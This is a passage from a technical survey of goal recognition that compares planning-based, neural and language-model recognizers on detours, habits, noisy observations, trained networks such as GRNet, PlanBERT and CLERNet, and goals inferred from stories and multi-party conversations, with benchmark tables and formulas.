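| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.997 |

After the fourth action, the recognizer gives the true goal, goal 2, a probability of only 0.12. It recovers as soon as B reaches C, because the whole sequence would be an even longer detour on the way to goal 1. It may not recover if the trace has gaps. If Stack B A is the only visible action, goal 2 has a probability of 0.11, and there is no later evidence to correct the mistake.

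The 2009 test does worse. It rules out goal 2 after the fourth action and goal 1 after the fifth, because no six-action plan for either goal contains the detour.

Counting action landmarks also gives the wrong answer after four actions, and it takes longer to recover than the 2010 method. Stack B A is a landmark for goal 1, and the count doesn't go down when the agent takes B off again. Both goals have 3/5 of their landmarks after six actions and 4/5 after seven, and goal 2 has a higher share only after the last action.

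Lowering β makes the cost-based method penalize detours less. With β = 0.5, goal 2 keeps a probability of 0.27 after the fourth action. But a lower β weakens the evidence from efficient agents, and the method treats all detours of the same length as equally likely, even though people's detours often follow a pattern.

### Habits and preferred routes

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the store are equally short, and this person always takes the one that starts north, through a park. If the person walks east one morning, a recognizer that assumes only that people take shortest routes can't tell which place is the goal, because a shortest route to each starts east, but anyone who knows the habit would infer the workplace.

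The problem arises even though this person wastes no steps, because the cost-based formula has a prior probability for each goal but none for each route. A modeller could assign slightly lower costs to the park streets in the domain model, but would first have to know about the habit.

Elhadad and colleagues learn habits from examples. For each candidate goal g, they train a policy π_g, which predicts the agent's next action from the current state, to imitate recorded trips to that goal. The recognizer then compares the predictions with the T observed actions:

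score(g) = −(1/T) · Σ ‖π_g(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

Here sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the action the agent took. The recognizer chooses the goal whose policy has the smallest average error.

They tested three versions of this method on a small grid with two goals. The artificial agent always went north and then east to one goal, and east and then south to the other. The baseline recognizer had learned efficient routes by trial and error. The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

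F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision, which is how often the recognizer is right when it names a goal, and recall, which is the share of a goal's cases that it finds. With the first 20 to 40% of each trip visible, all three imitation-based versions scored 1.0, while the baseline scored about 0.3 to 0.5, roughly chance level.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because any program that had learned the agent's habit could identify the goal from its first move. The experiment does show that assuming an agent is efficient can prevent a recognizer from using informative evidence. The baseline wasn't a planner, but a planner that treats both routes to the store as equally good would have the same problem.

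In a second test, the agent made pointless turns before each move. With six candidate goals and 30% of the trip visible, the imitation-based versions scored between 0.77 and 0.84 and the baseline scored 0.57. When the agent was efficient, the baseline scored 0.87, within the imitation-based versions' range of 0.79 to 0.92. These figures come from simulated agents, with only three test trips per goal, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would handle real people's habits.

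Goal recognition can fail even when agents are efficient, because their plans vary. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a blocks world example in which, with half the actions visible, the landmark recognizer identified the goal from only one of five plans that led to it.

### Language models and flawed behaviour

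A language model might do better with odd behaviour because it was trained on so much text about people. A user could also describe a habit to it in plain words, such as "she likes to walk through the park", instead of changing a cost function. No one appears to have tested prompted recognizers on detours or habits in PDDL domains.

The closest test uses plans based on false beliefs. Sikes and Sreedharan added two to four random facts to a person's beliefs about the initial state and kept only cases in which these false facts made the person's plan shorter and impossible to carry out. In the four-block example, someone who wrongly believes that C is clear might plan Pick-up B, Stack B A, Pick-up D, Stack D C. The last step fails because A is still on C.

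The language models received the plan, the true and imagined initial states, and part of the person's goal. An answer counted as correct only if it named the full goal and nothing else. Qwen3.5-27B did best in the rover domain, with 52%, and scored 19% in blocks world and 12% in a satellite domain. Gemma-4-26B's scores ranged from 4% to 31%. Slightly rewording the prompt reduced Qwen's score in the satellite domain from 12% to 1%.

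Without a list of candidate goals, a model must decide which facts at the end of the plan the person wanted and which are side effects. In blocks world, a quarter of Qwen's answers included facts that weren't part of the goal. This difficulty is separate from the person's false beliefs, so the low scores don't show that false beliefs confuse language models. The plans were also efficient given what the person believed, so they don't test how models handle the wasted steps that mislead cost-based recognizers.

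A planning-based recognizer could use the person's imagined initial state instead of the true one and treat the plan as efficient. The small example doesn't require this, because the 2010 method allows for unseen actions. It would treat the agent moving A off C as one of these and still infer goal 1.

In *Neurosymbolic Active Goal Recognition in Partially Observable Environments*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated four types of agent in a grid world, including one that avoids walls. They trained a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to predict an agent's next action from its type and goal. A symbolic recognizer then used these predictions to update its estimates of the agent's type and goal.

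The recognizer did worse with the model's predictions than without them in all nine combinations of grid size and starting distance. Its average score, which rewards settling on the true goal early, fell from about 30% to 26%. When the recognizer used only the model's high-confidence predictions, the average returned to 30%. In this test, the trained model did no better than a simple prediction rule based on distance.

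### Misread actions

Suppose the agent is pursuing goal 1, but a camera records its fourth action as Stack B C instead of Stack B A. The 2010 method gives goal 2 a probability of 0.88. If the camera records the last two actions correctly, the probability of goal 1 rises to 0.98, because putting D on C would be a long detour for goal 2. One error can therefore determine this method's answer when there are few other observations, but may do little harm among several correct ones.

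Some recognizers lack this tolerance. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (2022) compares three of them in two domains. In the computer game Minecraft, an agent tries to obtain food such as bread or pumpkin pie. In Monroe, an agent does disaster relief work such as clearing roads. The first recognizer is the 2018 HTN planner of Höller and colleagues. The second treats actions like words in a sentence and parses them with a grammar of plans. The third works by analogy. It finds the stored task that most resembles the observations, replaces the matching actions with that task, and repeats until it reaches a goal.

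The researchers deleted each action with a set probability, or replaced each parameter (the object an action applies to) with a random object. The table gives F1 scores.

| Data | HTN planner | Grammar | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, unaltered | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Minecraft, 25% of actions missing | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Minecraft, 75% of actions missing | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Minecraft, 75% of parameters wrong | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
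| Monroe, unaltered | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Monroe, 25% of actions missing | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Monroe, 25% of parameters wrong | 0.03 | 0.003 | about 0.4 |

When a quarter of the parameters in Monroe were wrong, the HTN and grammar recognizers did worse than random guessing, probably because they check types strictly. If the modeled action is harvesting wheat but the recorded action is harvesting a chicken, the observation matches nothing and recognition fails.

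Missing actions hurt the HTN recognizer because it requires the observations to match the beginning of a plan exactly. Actions can be missing even without artificial errors. For example, a Minecraft agent already standing next to a chicken skips the planned step of walking to it. The recognizer's F1 score was 1.0 on plans taken straight from the agent's planner, but 0.73 on records of what the agent then did in the game.

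The analogy recognizer needs only a close match, so its scores hardly changed. They rose slightly as Minecraft actions were deleted, probably because most of those actions were common ones that don't distinguish the goals. But the analogy recognizer was much weaker than the other two on clean Monroe data.

These results apply to recognizers that require an exact match, not to all planning-based methods. The landmark recognizer and the 2010 method both allow gaps. According to the same study, Sohrabi and colleagues found in 2016 that wrong observations can be harder to handle than missing ones for some planning-based recognizers, and that penalties reduce the problem. With penalties, a recognizer can leave an observation unexplained at a fixed cost. In the camera example, a six-action plan for goal 1 would explain the first four observations. Adding a penalty of 1 for the unexplained false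 action would bring the total cost to 7, compared with 8 for a plan that includes that action.

### Skipping observations that don't fit

In 2023, Amado, Pereira and Meneguzzi, in *Robust Neuro-Symbolic Goal and Plan Recognition*, combined a planning model with a neural network to handle both gaps and errors. Their recognizer observes states instead of actions and tries to rebuild the agent's path to each candidate goal:

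1. Start from the initial state and check whether a single action leads to the next observed state.
2. If none does, assume that a state is missing. Predict the next state and check again.
3. If the path can't reach an observation but can reach a later one, treat the earlier observation as wrong and skip it.
4. Choose the goal whose path includes the most observations. If there is a tie, choose the shortest path.

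For each prediction, the program lists every state that one action can produce. A neural network trained on earlier plans estimates which facts will hold next, and the program discards the states that differ too much from this estimate. From the rest, it picks the state s with the lowest value of

(h(s, o) + h(s, G)) / 2

where h estimates the number of actions needed to get from s to the next observation o or to the goal G.

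Amado and colleagues compared this combined version with versions that use only the network or only the planning estimate, and with Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method. Each domain had 100 problems with six candidate goals and between 10 and 100% of the states visible. For the noisy problems, they replaced 10 or 20% of the observations with wrong ones. The table gives precision.

| Domain | Wrong observations | Combined | Network only | Planning estimate only | 2009 method |
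|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 0% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Blocks world | 10% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Blocks world | 20% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Logistics | 0% | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Logistics | 10% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Logistics | 20% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

In blocks world, with a fifth of the observations wrong, the combined version lost only four percentage points of accuracy, while the 2009 method fell below the 17% expected from random guessing. The network clearly helped there. In Logistics, where vehicles deliver packages, the version without a network was barely affected by the errors and did slightly better than the combined one. Tolerating wrong observations therefore doesn't always require learning, and being able to skip an observation may be enough.

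The new method might compare less well with a stronger baseline. The 2009 method tries to include every observation in its plans, so wrong observations are bound to worsen its results. Amado and colleagues left the 2010 method out of the noisy tests, saying it ran out of time or did worse than the 2009 method. Yet on clean data the 2010 method had higher precision than the 2009 method in both of these domains, at 0.73 in blocks world and 0.60 in Logistics. The combined method also needs training data, here 80 plans per domain.

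### Language models and noise

Gusmão and colleagues suggest that language models' approximate reasoning might give them an advantage when some observations are wrong. They excluded noisy problems, and no one appears to have tested this hypothesis. A language model has no type checker that stops it at the first mismatch, and it could dismiss an observation of someone harvesting a chicken as an obvious mistake.

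The models may not handle wrong actions reliably. They responded inconsistently when missing actions made a trace contradictory, and wrong actions can also make a trace look impossible.

How a recognizer should interpret an impossible action also depends on which faults the trace may contain. Such an action indicates an error somewhere if the trace is supposed to be complete, but if actions may be missing, it could simply mean that an earlier action wasn't recorded. A fair test would therefore have to state in the prompt whether actions may be missing, wrong or both. Researchers could run this test on the public benchmark's noisy problems.

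## Neural recognisers trained on plans

A trained recognizer is a neural network that learns to predict goals from thousands of example plans in one domain. Most of the work covered here comes from a group at the University of Brescia in Italy. The group uses methods from language processing and treats a plan like a sentence whose words are actions.

### GRNet

*Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2023) introduced GRNet, which is a recurrent network, not a language model. It processes the observed actions one at a time and carries information forward. Each action is represented by an arbitrary number, and GRNet receives no other input, such as a PDDL model or the initial state.

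In the version of blocks world they used, with up to 22 blocks, there are 968 possible actions and 506 facts that could be part of a goal. GRNet works in five steps:

1. Convert each observed action into a list of numbers learned during training.
2. Pass these lists in order through a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, a recurrent design that can retain information over long sequences.
3. Combine the results into one summary of the trace, using learned weights for how much each action matters.
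4. From the summary, compute a score o_f between 0 and 1 for each fact f. A score near 1 means that f probably belongs to the goal.
5. Add up the scores of the facts in each candidate goal G:

S(G) = Σ o_f, summed over the facts f in G

In an example from Chiari and colleagues, an agent picks up C, stacks it on B and picks up F. The two candidate goals are "F is on C and C is on B" and "G is on H and H is on F". The network scores "C is on B" at 1.000, "F is on C" at 0.017, and the other two facts at 0.003 and 0.000. Adding the scores for each goal's facts gives 1.017 for the first goal and 0.003 for the second, so the first is selected.

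GRNet scores individual facts and sums those scores for each candidate goal, so one network can handle any list of goals made up of the facts it scores. Several earlier neural recognisers worked only for the list they were trained on. A drawback of GRNet's method is that an extra fact can never lower the sum, which favours goals with more facts.

For each domain, Chiari and colleagues generated random planning problems, solved them with a planner called LPG and kept 30 to 70% of the actions in each plan. This gave 55,000 traces, each paired with the true goal. Training adjusts the network to reduce the error

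L = −Σ [y_f · log o_f + (1 − y_f) · log(1 − o_f)]

where y_f is 1 if the fact f is in the true goal and 0 if not. The network therefore learns a separate yes-or-no answer for each fact.

### GRNet against the landmark recognizer

The main test had 1,000 problems in each of six domains, with plans from a different planner, LAMA. Chiari and colleagues call their main measure accuracy, but they divide the credit when goals tie, so it is the measure called precision in earlier sections. The table shows the average over the six domains. The last column gives results for a program that combines both recognizers.

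| Observability | Landmarks | GRNet | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| 30% | 51.1% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 67.7% | 80.4% | 88.3% |
| 70% | 82.2% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| 100% | 92.8% | 94.4% | 97.8% |

GRNet was also faster, at 0.06 seconds per problem against 1.16 seconds, not counting training.

GRNet's lead over the landmark recognizer is smaller on the public benchmark's problems than on the new ones. Chiari's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning Approaches to Goal Recognition*, gives results for both sets. At 10% observability, GRNet averaged 39% on the public problems and the landmark recognizer 36%. The new problems use the same candidate lists but more varied initial states. GRNet scored about the same on both sets, so its lead is larger on the new problems mostly because the landmark recognizer did worse there.

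On the public blocks world problems, GRNet had no advantage over the landmark recognizer when only 10% of actions were visible. With thresholds that made both return an average of 2.8 goals, the landmark recognizer included the true goal in 52% of problems and GRNet in 51%. With every action visible, GRNet's precision was 93%. GPT-OSS, the best prompted model tested by Gusmão and colleagues, reached 95% on what appear to be the same 92 problems, without training for the task.

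The combined program first puts the two recognizers' scores on the same scale. If x_G is a recognizer's score for goal G, the rescaled score is

σ(x)_G = exp(x_G) / Σ exp(x_G′)

where the sum runs over all candidates G′. It then adds the two rescaled scores for each goal. On the new problems, this simple method beat both recognizers in every domain at every level of observability. The two must therefore make partly different mistakes, which makes sense because one uses patterns in past plans and the other uses the rules of the domain.

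### PlanBERT

The group also tried a design from language processing. BERT is a language model from 2018 that learns by filling in words hidden from a text. It is a transformer, a network that compares all the words in a sequence with each other. If X is a table with one row of numbers per word, each comparison computes

Z = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d) · V, with Q = X · W_q, K = X · W_k and V = X · W_v

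The W tables are learned, d is a scaling constant, and softmax turns each row of comparisons into weights that add up to 1, as in the formula for σ above. Each row of Z then represents one word as a weighted mixture of information from the whole sequence. BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, which suits traces with missing actions.

*A Preliminary Study on BERT applied to Automated Planning* (Serina, Chiari and colleagues, 2022) trained a BERT model on plans from three domains. Each complete action counted as one word, so the vocabulary had over 49,000 entries. Training took almost 130 hours on two graphics processors. The model correctly filled in 71% of the hidden actions when 10% were hidden, but only 33% when half were. The study didn't test goal recognition.

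Chiari's thesis describes an improved version, PlanBERT, with a separate model for each domain. PlanBERT splits actions into parts, so "Stack B A" becomes three words. In Satellite, a domain about scheduling observations from space, this reduces the vocabulary from 33,225 entries to 83. The network has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and represents each word with 768 numbers.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model receives an initial state, a goal and a complete plan with some words hidden, and learns to fill them in. For the four-block example, the plan might be:

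```
Unstack A C, Put-down A, Pick-up B, ____ B A, Pick-up D, Stack D C
```

The missing word is Stack. This stage used between 154,000 and 252,000 plans per domain, also generated with LPG.

In the second stage, Chiari replaced the output layer with one that, like GRNet's, scores each possible goal fact. Chiari then trained the model on partial traces from 25,000 plans per domain, each paired with its goal. The input still includes the initial state, but the goal is left blank. The recognised goal is the candidate whose facts have the highest total score.

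With half the words in a plan hidden, PlanBERT filled them in correctly 90 to 97% of the time, depending on the domain. Chiari sees this as evidence that the model understands how a domain works, but some of the gaps are easy. In the example above, the two blocks after the gap rule out Pick-up and Put-down, and the hand already holds B, so only Stack is possible. Predicting the next word was harder. Given the initial state, the goal and the first 25 words of a plan, PlanBERT was right 67 to 82% of the time.

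### Plans instead of text

PlanBERT has the architecture of a language model but was trained only on plans, so it lacks the general knowledge that prompted models may draw on. A word such as "Stack" starts as an arbitrary symbol, and the model has to learn its use from examples. New names for the same objects need not affect PlanBERT, because a simple program can translate them into the names used in training.

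A general language model trained on ordinary text and then fine-tuned for goal recognition in PDDL domains might do better than a model with only one of these kinds of training, but no one appears to have published a test of this. In 2025 the Brescia group listed a GPT-based recognizer as future work.

### PlanBERT's results

The table shows PlanBERT's precision on the same new problems as GRNet. The figures in brackets are the differences from GRNet in percentage points. In Depots, trucks and hoists move packages, and in Zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers.

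| Domain | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 23.0 (+0.2) | 56.3 (+4.0) | 78.1 (+7.0) | 89.7 (+4.8) | 87.0 (−5.0) |
| Depots | 36.1 (+3.1) | 74.8 (+15.0) | 89.3 (+14.6) | 95.2 (+10.3) | 96.4 (+4.4) |
| Driverlog | 38.9 (−0.9) | 75.4 (+10.0) | 91.1 (+12.7) | 96.9 (+10.7) | 98.2 (+7.4) |
| Logistics | 32.3 (−6.9) | 66.8 (−2.0) | 82.2 (+1.8) | 91.2 (+2.0) | 93.3 (−0.6) |
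| Satellite | 44.1 (−1.4) | 71.9 (−3.2) | 84.7 (−3.6) | 91.6 (−4.5) | 93.6 (−5.1) |
| Zenotravel | 41.8 (−6.2) | 81.1 (+4.2) | 96.6 (+7.4) | 99.7 (+2.9) | 100.0 (+1.3) |

PlanBERT did better than GRNet in 19 of the 30 cases, mostly when 30 to 70% of the actions were visible. Its precision in blocks world was lower with every action visible than with 70%, even though the extra actions can only add information. This may be because the second stage of training included no complete traces.

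It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the BERT design. PlanBERT receives the initial state, which GRNet doesn't, and was trained on several times as many plans. Chiari didn't test these differences separately.

The thesis compares PlanBERT only with GRNet. The program that combines GRNet with landmarks is stronger than GRNet alone, and its average precision is higher than PlanBERT's at every level of observability. The gap is 10 percentage points at 10% observability and about 1 point at 50% and 70%. PlanBERT beats the combined program in 10 of the 30 cases, all in Depots, Driverlog and Zenotravel.

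Those are also the three domains for which Serina (2025), in *Deep Learning approaches to Goal Recognition*, reports average improvements of 8%, 9% and 4% over the state of the art. Serina doesn't name the baseline, but it was probably GRNet, because in the thesis PlanBERT's average gains in these domains are 9.5, 8.0 and 1.9 percentage points over GRNet and 16 to 22 points over the landmark recognizer. Serina gives no figures for Logistics and Satellite, the two domains in which PlanBERT did worse than GRNet on average.

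### CLERNet for online recognition

GRNet and PlanBERT give one answer for a whole trace. CLERNet, from Serina and colleagues, updates its answer after each action. Like GRNet, it uses an LSTM, but it also learns which part of the goal each action serves.

This information comes from causal links. Two actions have a causal link if the first makes true a fact that the second needs, and no action in between makes it false again. In the four-block example, Pick-up B puts B in the hand, which Stack B A requires, so both actions get the label "B is on A". Pick-up D and Stack D C get the label "D is on C". Unstack A C serves both parts of the goal. One version of CLERNet gives it both labels, while the other gives it only the label of the nearest action that depends on it.

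After each action, the network scores every possible goal fact, and a fixed procedure adds these scores to the earlier ones. If a fact's score exceeds 0.4, the procedure resets the total of every fact that can't be true alongside it. After Stack B A, for example, a high score for "B is on A" resets the totals of "D is on A" and "B is on C", the two facts of goal 2. If the agent later moved B to C, a high score for "B is on C" would reset the total of "B is on A", so the recognizer could recover from a detour.

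Serina and colleagues used two measures. The first is the share of steps at which the recognizer's top answer is right. The second, called convergence, is the share of steps at which the answer is right and stays right until the end. If a recognizer is right after the first action of six, wrong after the next two and right after the last three, it scores 4/6 on the first measure and 3/6 on convergence. The table shows averages over the six domains, using the nearest-action labels for CLERNet.

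| Recognizer | Steps with the right answer | Convergence | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning-based (2018) | 52.9% | 51.1% | 920 ms |
| GRNet, run after each action | 57.1% | 50.9% | 6 ms |
| CLERNet | 59.8% | 56.0% | 6 ms |

CLERNet was about 150 times as fast as the planning-based recognizer, which uses both a planner and landmarks. It was also more accurate on average, though the planning-based recognizer did better in Satellite and gave the best early answers in Depots. Serina's summary reports that CLERNet improved on the state of the art by 3% and 5%. These figures match its gains over GRNet but not those over the planning-based recognizer, which suggests that the summary used GRNet as the baseline.

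A network trained for a whole domain can be less accurate than a program trained on a single problem, at least when the problem is small. Serina and colleagues compared CLERNet with GRAQL, which uses trial and error to learn how to reach each candidate goal. On ten blocks world problems with five or six blocks and four candidate goals, GRAQL was right at 83% of steps and CLERNet at 49%. On ten problems with 8 to 11 blocks and 20 candidates, GRAQL trained for over an hour on each problem and was never right, while CLERNet was again right at 49% of steps.

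### Calling a planner when the network is unsure

A network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, and it offers no guarantee like that of the exact 2009 planning method. *Fast and Slow Goal Recognition* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines a neural network with planning. The program runs GRNet first and calls the planner only if the network's answer fails one of two checks. It ranks goals by the average score of their facts instead of the sum, so extra facts no longer give a candidate an automatic advantage.

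The first check, called confidence, is the difference between the average scores of the top two goals. The second, called experience, looks at the facts in the top goal that the network scored above 0.5. It measures how often the network had been right in earlier tests when it predicted those facts. There are three possible outcomes:

- If both values are high enough, the program returns the network's answer.
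- If only experience is high enough, the planner examines the goals with nearly equal scores.
- If experience is too low, the planner examines every candidate.

After three actions of the four-block example, a well-trained network should score the two goals about equally, so the planner would check both and find that both fit. If the planner runs out of time, the program returns the network's answer. The program also saves the planner's solutions and uses them to train the network further.

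The next table gives precision and average time per problem at 50% observability, after training on 24,000 plans. The agents always followed optimal plans, the case the 2009 method was designed for.

| Domain | Network | Planner | Both | Planner's time | Time with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 62.9% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 183 min | 42 min |
| Depots | 77.1% | 94.2% | 92.3% | 72 min | 3 min |
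| Logistics | 71.2% | 66.5% | 78.7% | 174 min | 50 min |
| Zenotravel | 87.3% | 97.2% | 93.4% | 93 min | 1 min |

The combined program was much faster than the planner alone, but its precision was 2 to 4 percentage points lower in three domains. In Logistics, it beat the planner because the planner often reached its 30-minute limit per planning task. An average of 42 or 50 minutes is still far too slow for online recognition.

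The checks don't catch every mistake. In Depots, the network was so poor after training on 6,000 plans that the program always used the planner and matched its precision of 94.2%. After 12,000 plans, the network passed the checks more often but was right in only 61% of problems, and the combined precision fell to 87.8%. More training raised it to 92.3%.

### Training data and fixed vocabularies

GRNet needs no domain model to recognize a goal, but Chiari and colleagues needed one to generate the 55,000 training examples with a planner. Without a model, researchers would have to collect thousands of real plans with known goals. In the Satellite domain, training on a fifth of the examples reduced precision to below 40%, even with 70% of the actions visible. Doubling the training set improved the results only slightly.

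A new domain requires a new network, although training one can be quick. CLERNet took about an hour to train on ordinary processors, and the network can then solve any number of problems in that domain. Some learning also seems to carry over between domains. In the 2022 BERT study, the model needed 40 passes through the data to learn its first domain, but fewer than 10 for each of the next two.

The number of objects is also fixed in advance. With n blocks, blocks world has 2n² possible actions and n² + n possible goal facts. Adding a 23rd block to GRNet's 22 would create 90 actions the network can't take as input and 46 facts it can't predict. PlanBERT would need only one new word for the block, but its output layer would lack the same 46 facts. A planner or landmark recognizer needs no retraining, because the same action definitions apply to any number of blocks.

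### Dependence on the planner

A network trained on a planner's output may learn patterns specific to that planner, such as always moving certain blocks first, and do worse on plans from other sources. Chiari and colleagues partly tested for this by training GRNet on plans from LPG and testing it on plans from LAMA. But Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that the planners used to build existing goal recognition datasets share a bias because they all rely on heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to decide which actions to try first.

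To reduce this bias, they generated five different plans for each goal and measured how many of the five a recognizer could solve. They tested only the landmark recognizer. At 50% observability, it scored 90% on a measure similar to precision when solving one of the five plans was enough, and 54% when it had to solve all five. When every action was visible, the scores were 95% and 93%.

This is weak evidence of planner bias. The five traces also differ in which actions are missing, and that would explain why the difference almost disappears when every action is visible.

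The problem could be worse for trained networks than for landmark-based methods, because the networks learn directly from the planner's choices, while landmarks are the same whichever plan the agent follows. No one appears to have tested GRNet, PlanBERT or CLERNet on several different plans for each goal, or on plans made by people.

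## Inferring goals from stories and everyday descriptions

A short story might read, "Ana put flour, eggs and candles in her basket. Her brother Tom texted their mother that they were both stuck at work." Most readers will guess, without being given a list of possible goals, that Ana plans to bake a birthday cake and that Tom wants to keep it secret.

Ordinary text supplies the observations for a formal goal recognition problem and perhaps a few facts about the initial state, but no action model or candidate goals. Ana and Tom also have different goals, so a recognizer has to work out whose goal each action serves. Several answers can also be right. Ana wants to buy ingredients, bake a cake and please her mother, and which of these counts as her goal depends on how broadly one describes her actions.

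A planning-based recognizer can't run on such a text until someone writes the missing model, which takes work even for a short tale. The version of Aladdin in Wang and Kreminski's *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (2025) has five characters, two places and one object, but their model of it has 415 possible actions and 70 possible facts. The candidate goals are another obstacle, because existing methods for inferring a user's goal need the full set of possible goals in advance (*Robots That Take Initiative*, 2026).

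Few studies of goals in ordinary text compare language models directly with planning-based recognizers. Most compare language models only with each other and with people, although a language model can write candidate goals for a planner to check.

### Stories with one detail changed

*SAGA* (Vallurupalli, Erk and Ferraro, 2024) studies how small changes to a story affect what readers infer about a person's goal. It uses 886 five-sentence everyday stories and 951 slightly altered versions. In one story, a man tries to save a life and succeeds. In one altered version, a different action points to a different goal. In two others, he has the same goal, but the outcome and his likely next actions change.

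For each person in an original story, three annotators wrote an overarching goal, meaning the aim that explains as many of the person's actions as possible. This definition reduces the problem that goals can be described at different levels, and collecting three descriptions allows for more than one right answer. The annotators also recorded whether the person achieved the goal, what the person would probably do next and why. Other annotators then judged that about 90% of the goals still applied in the altered stories.

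Vallurupalli and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and several sizes of two older Google models, T5 and Flan-T5. They prompted the models, usually with three worked examples, and also fine-tuned some of the smaller ones on the new annotations. In the first task, each model wrote a person's goal, and human raters scored the goals for 50 stories on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Source of the goal | True to the story | Captures the intention | Intention score of 3 or more |
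|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.73 | 4.39 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4 | 4.74 | 3.87 | 38 of 50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.69 | 3.83 | 36 of 50 |
| Flan-T5, largest version | 4.66 | 4.00 | 40 of 50 |
| Flan-T5, small version, fine-tuned | 4.56 | 4.29 | 47 of 50 |

The GPT models inferred goals that were as true to the stories as people's, but they tended to summarize what happened instead of explaining why. For Ana, "to buy flour, eggs and candles" would be a true answer that only summarizes. The small fine-tuned model came close to people, but only when its prompt included three examples. Without them, its intention score was 3.65. Part of its advantage may come from having learned what kind of description the annotators preferred.

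The second task was to decide whether a goal from the original story still applied after the change. The F1 scores below measure how well the models found the goals that no longer applied.

| Model | All cases | Annotators agreed | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no longer applies" | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Flan-T5, largest version | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
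| Flan-T5, medium version, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved results on cases where the annotators agreed. Where they disagreed, no model in the table did much better than a program that always gives the same answer, as one would expect if those cases have no clear answer.

The models also had to write each person's next action. Raters scored the coherence of GPT-4's actions at 4.77 for original stories and 4.55 for altered ones, about the same as for actions written by people. The largest Flan-T5 model's score fell from 4.48 to 3.82. Vallurupalli and colleagues noticed that larger models sometimes continued an altered story as if it were the original. They suspect the models had memorized the originals, since Flan-T5's training data included them.

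Writing a plausible action was easier than judging one. When GPT-4 judged whether the next action from the original story was still likely in the altered one, its F1 score averaged 0.47 over the three possible answers, compared with 0.48 for always choosing the most common answer.

These results describe models from 2023 and earlier. No one appears to have published SAGA scores for newer ones.

### When the model knows the tale

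Wang and Kreminski found a similar problem with Aladdin, although they tested models on writing plans rather than recognizing goals. In their version, Jafar is a king and Aladdin is a knight who serves him. The model has to write a plan in which Jafar marries Jasmine and the genie dies. Whenever a character acts deliberately, the action must serve an intention that an earlier event in the plan gave them. For example, Aladdin may fetch the lamp because Jafar ordered him to.

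OpenAI's o1 wrote a valid plan in 14 of 30 attempts and Claude 3.7 in 15. GPT-4o, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 never did. Most of o1's failed plans were physically possible, but characters acted for reasons the plan hadn't established. In one, Aladdin killed a dragon because it seemed threatening, then took the lamp and cast a spell without any stated motive, despite an explicit warning against this in the prompt.

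Wang and Kreminski suggest that the models' knowledge of stories misled them. This is plausible but unproven, because the researchers didn't repeat the test with unfamiliar names, as others have done with planning domains. The models may instead have found it hard to keep track of several characters' intentions. In a spy story with no such rule, where the models planned only one character's actions, o1 and Claude 3.7 succeeded in all 30 attempts. In a third story, o1 wrote plans that followed the rules but defied common sense, so it doesn't always rely on what it knows.

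If familiar tales do mislead language models, they could cause errors in goal recognition too. In a retelling where Aladdin fetches the lamp out of loyalty to Jafar, a language model might wrongly infer that he wants to marry Jasmine. A planner does not draw on the familiar version. The planner Glaive solves the original Aladdin problem in 0.06 seconds, compared with about 100 seconds for o1, but someone must first write the planning model.

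### Several people in one conversation

Stories usually make clear who does what, but in a conversation a person may state someone else's goal. For *Multi-party Goal Tracking with LLMs* (2023), Addlesee, Lemon and colleagues recorded 29 conversations at a memory clinic in Paris between a patient, a companion and a robot whose replies a human operator chose. One person told the robot that their companion felt intimidated by it and wanted to know where to eat, so the goal was the companion's. People also shared goals ("we'd like a coffee") and answered each other's questions before the robot could.

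The researchers labelled the turns in which a goal was opened, answered or closed, and whose goal it was. For "we'd like a coffee", the label is:

```
G(U1+U2, drink(coffee))
```

G marks a new goal, and U1 and U2 are the two people who share it. The researchers hid the labels in part of each conversation and had models fill them in. A conversation counted as correct if every hidden label was broadly right, and as partly correct if at least 60% were.

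| Model | Share of conversations used as examples | Correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, fine-tuned | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DialogLED, fine-tuned | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | none | 34.5% | 79.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 7% | 62.3% | 94.2% |

DialogLED is a language model designed for long conversations. The GPT-3.5 figures come from the best of six prompts, which explained the reasoning behind the labels for an invented turn. With the other five prompts and the same examples, GPT-3.5 got between 29% and 46% of conversations right. Choosing the best prompt after the test somewhat inflates GPT-3.5's results, but when given examples, it did far better than the fine-tuned models even with its worst prompt.

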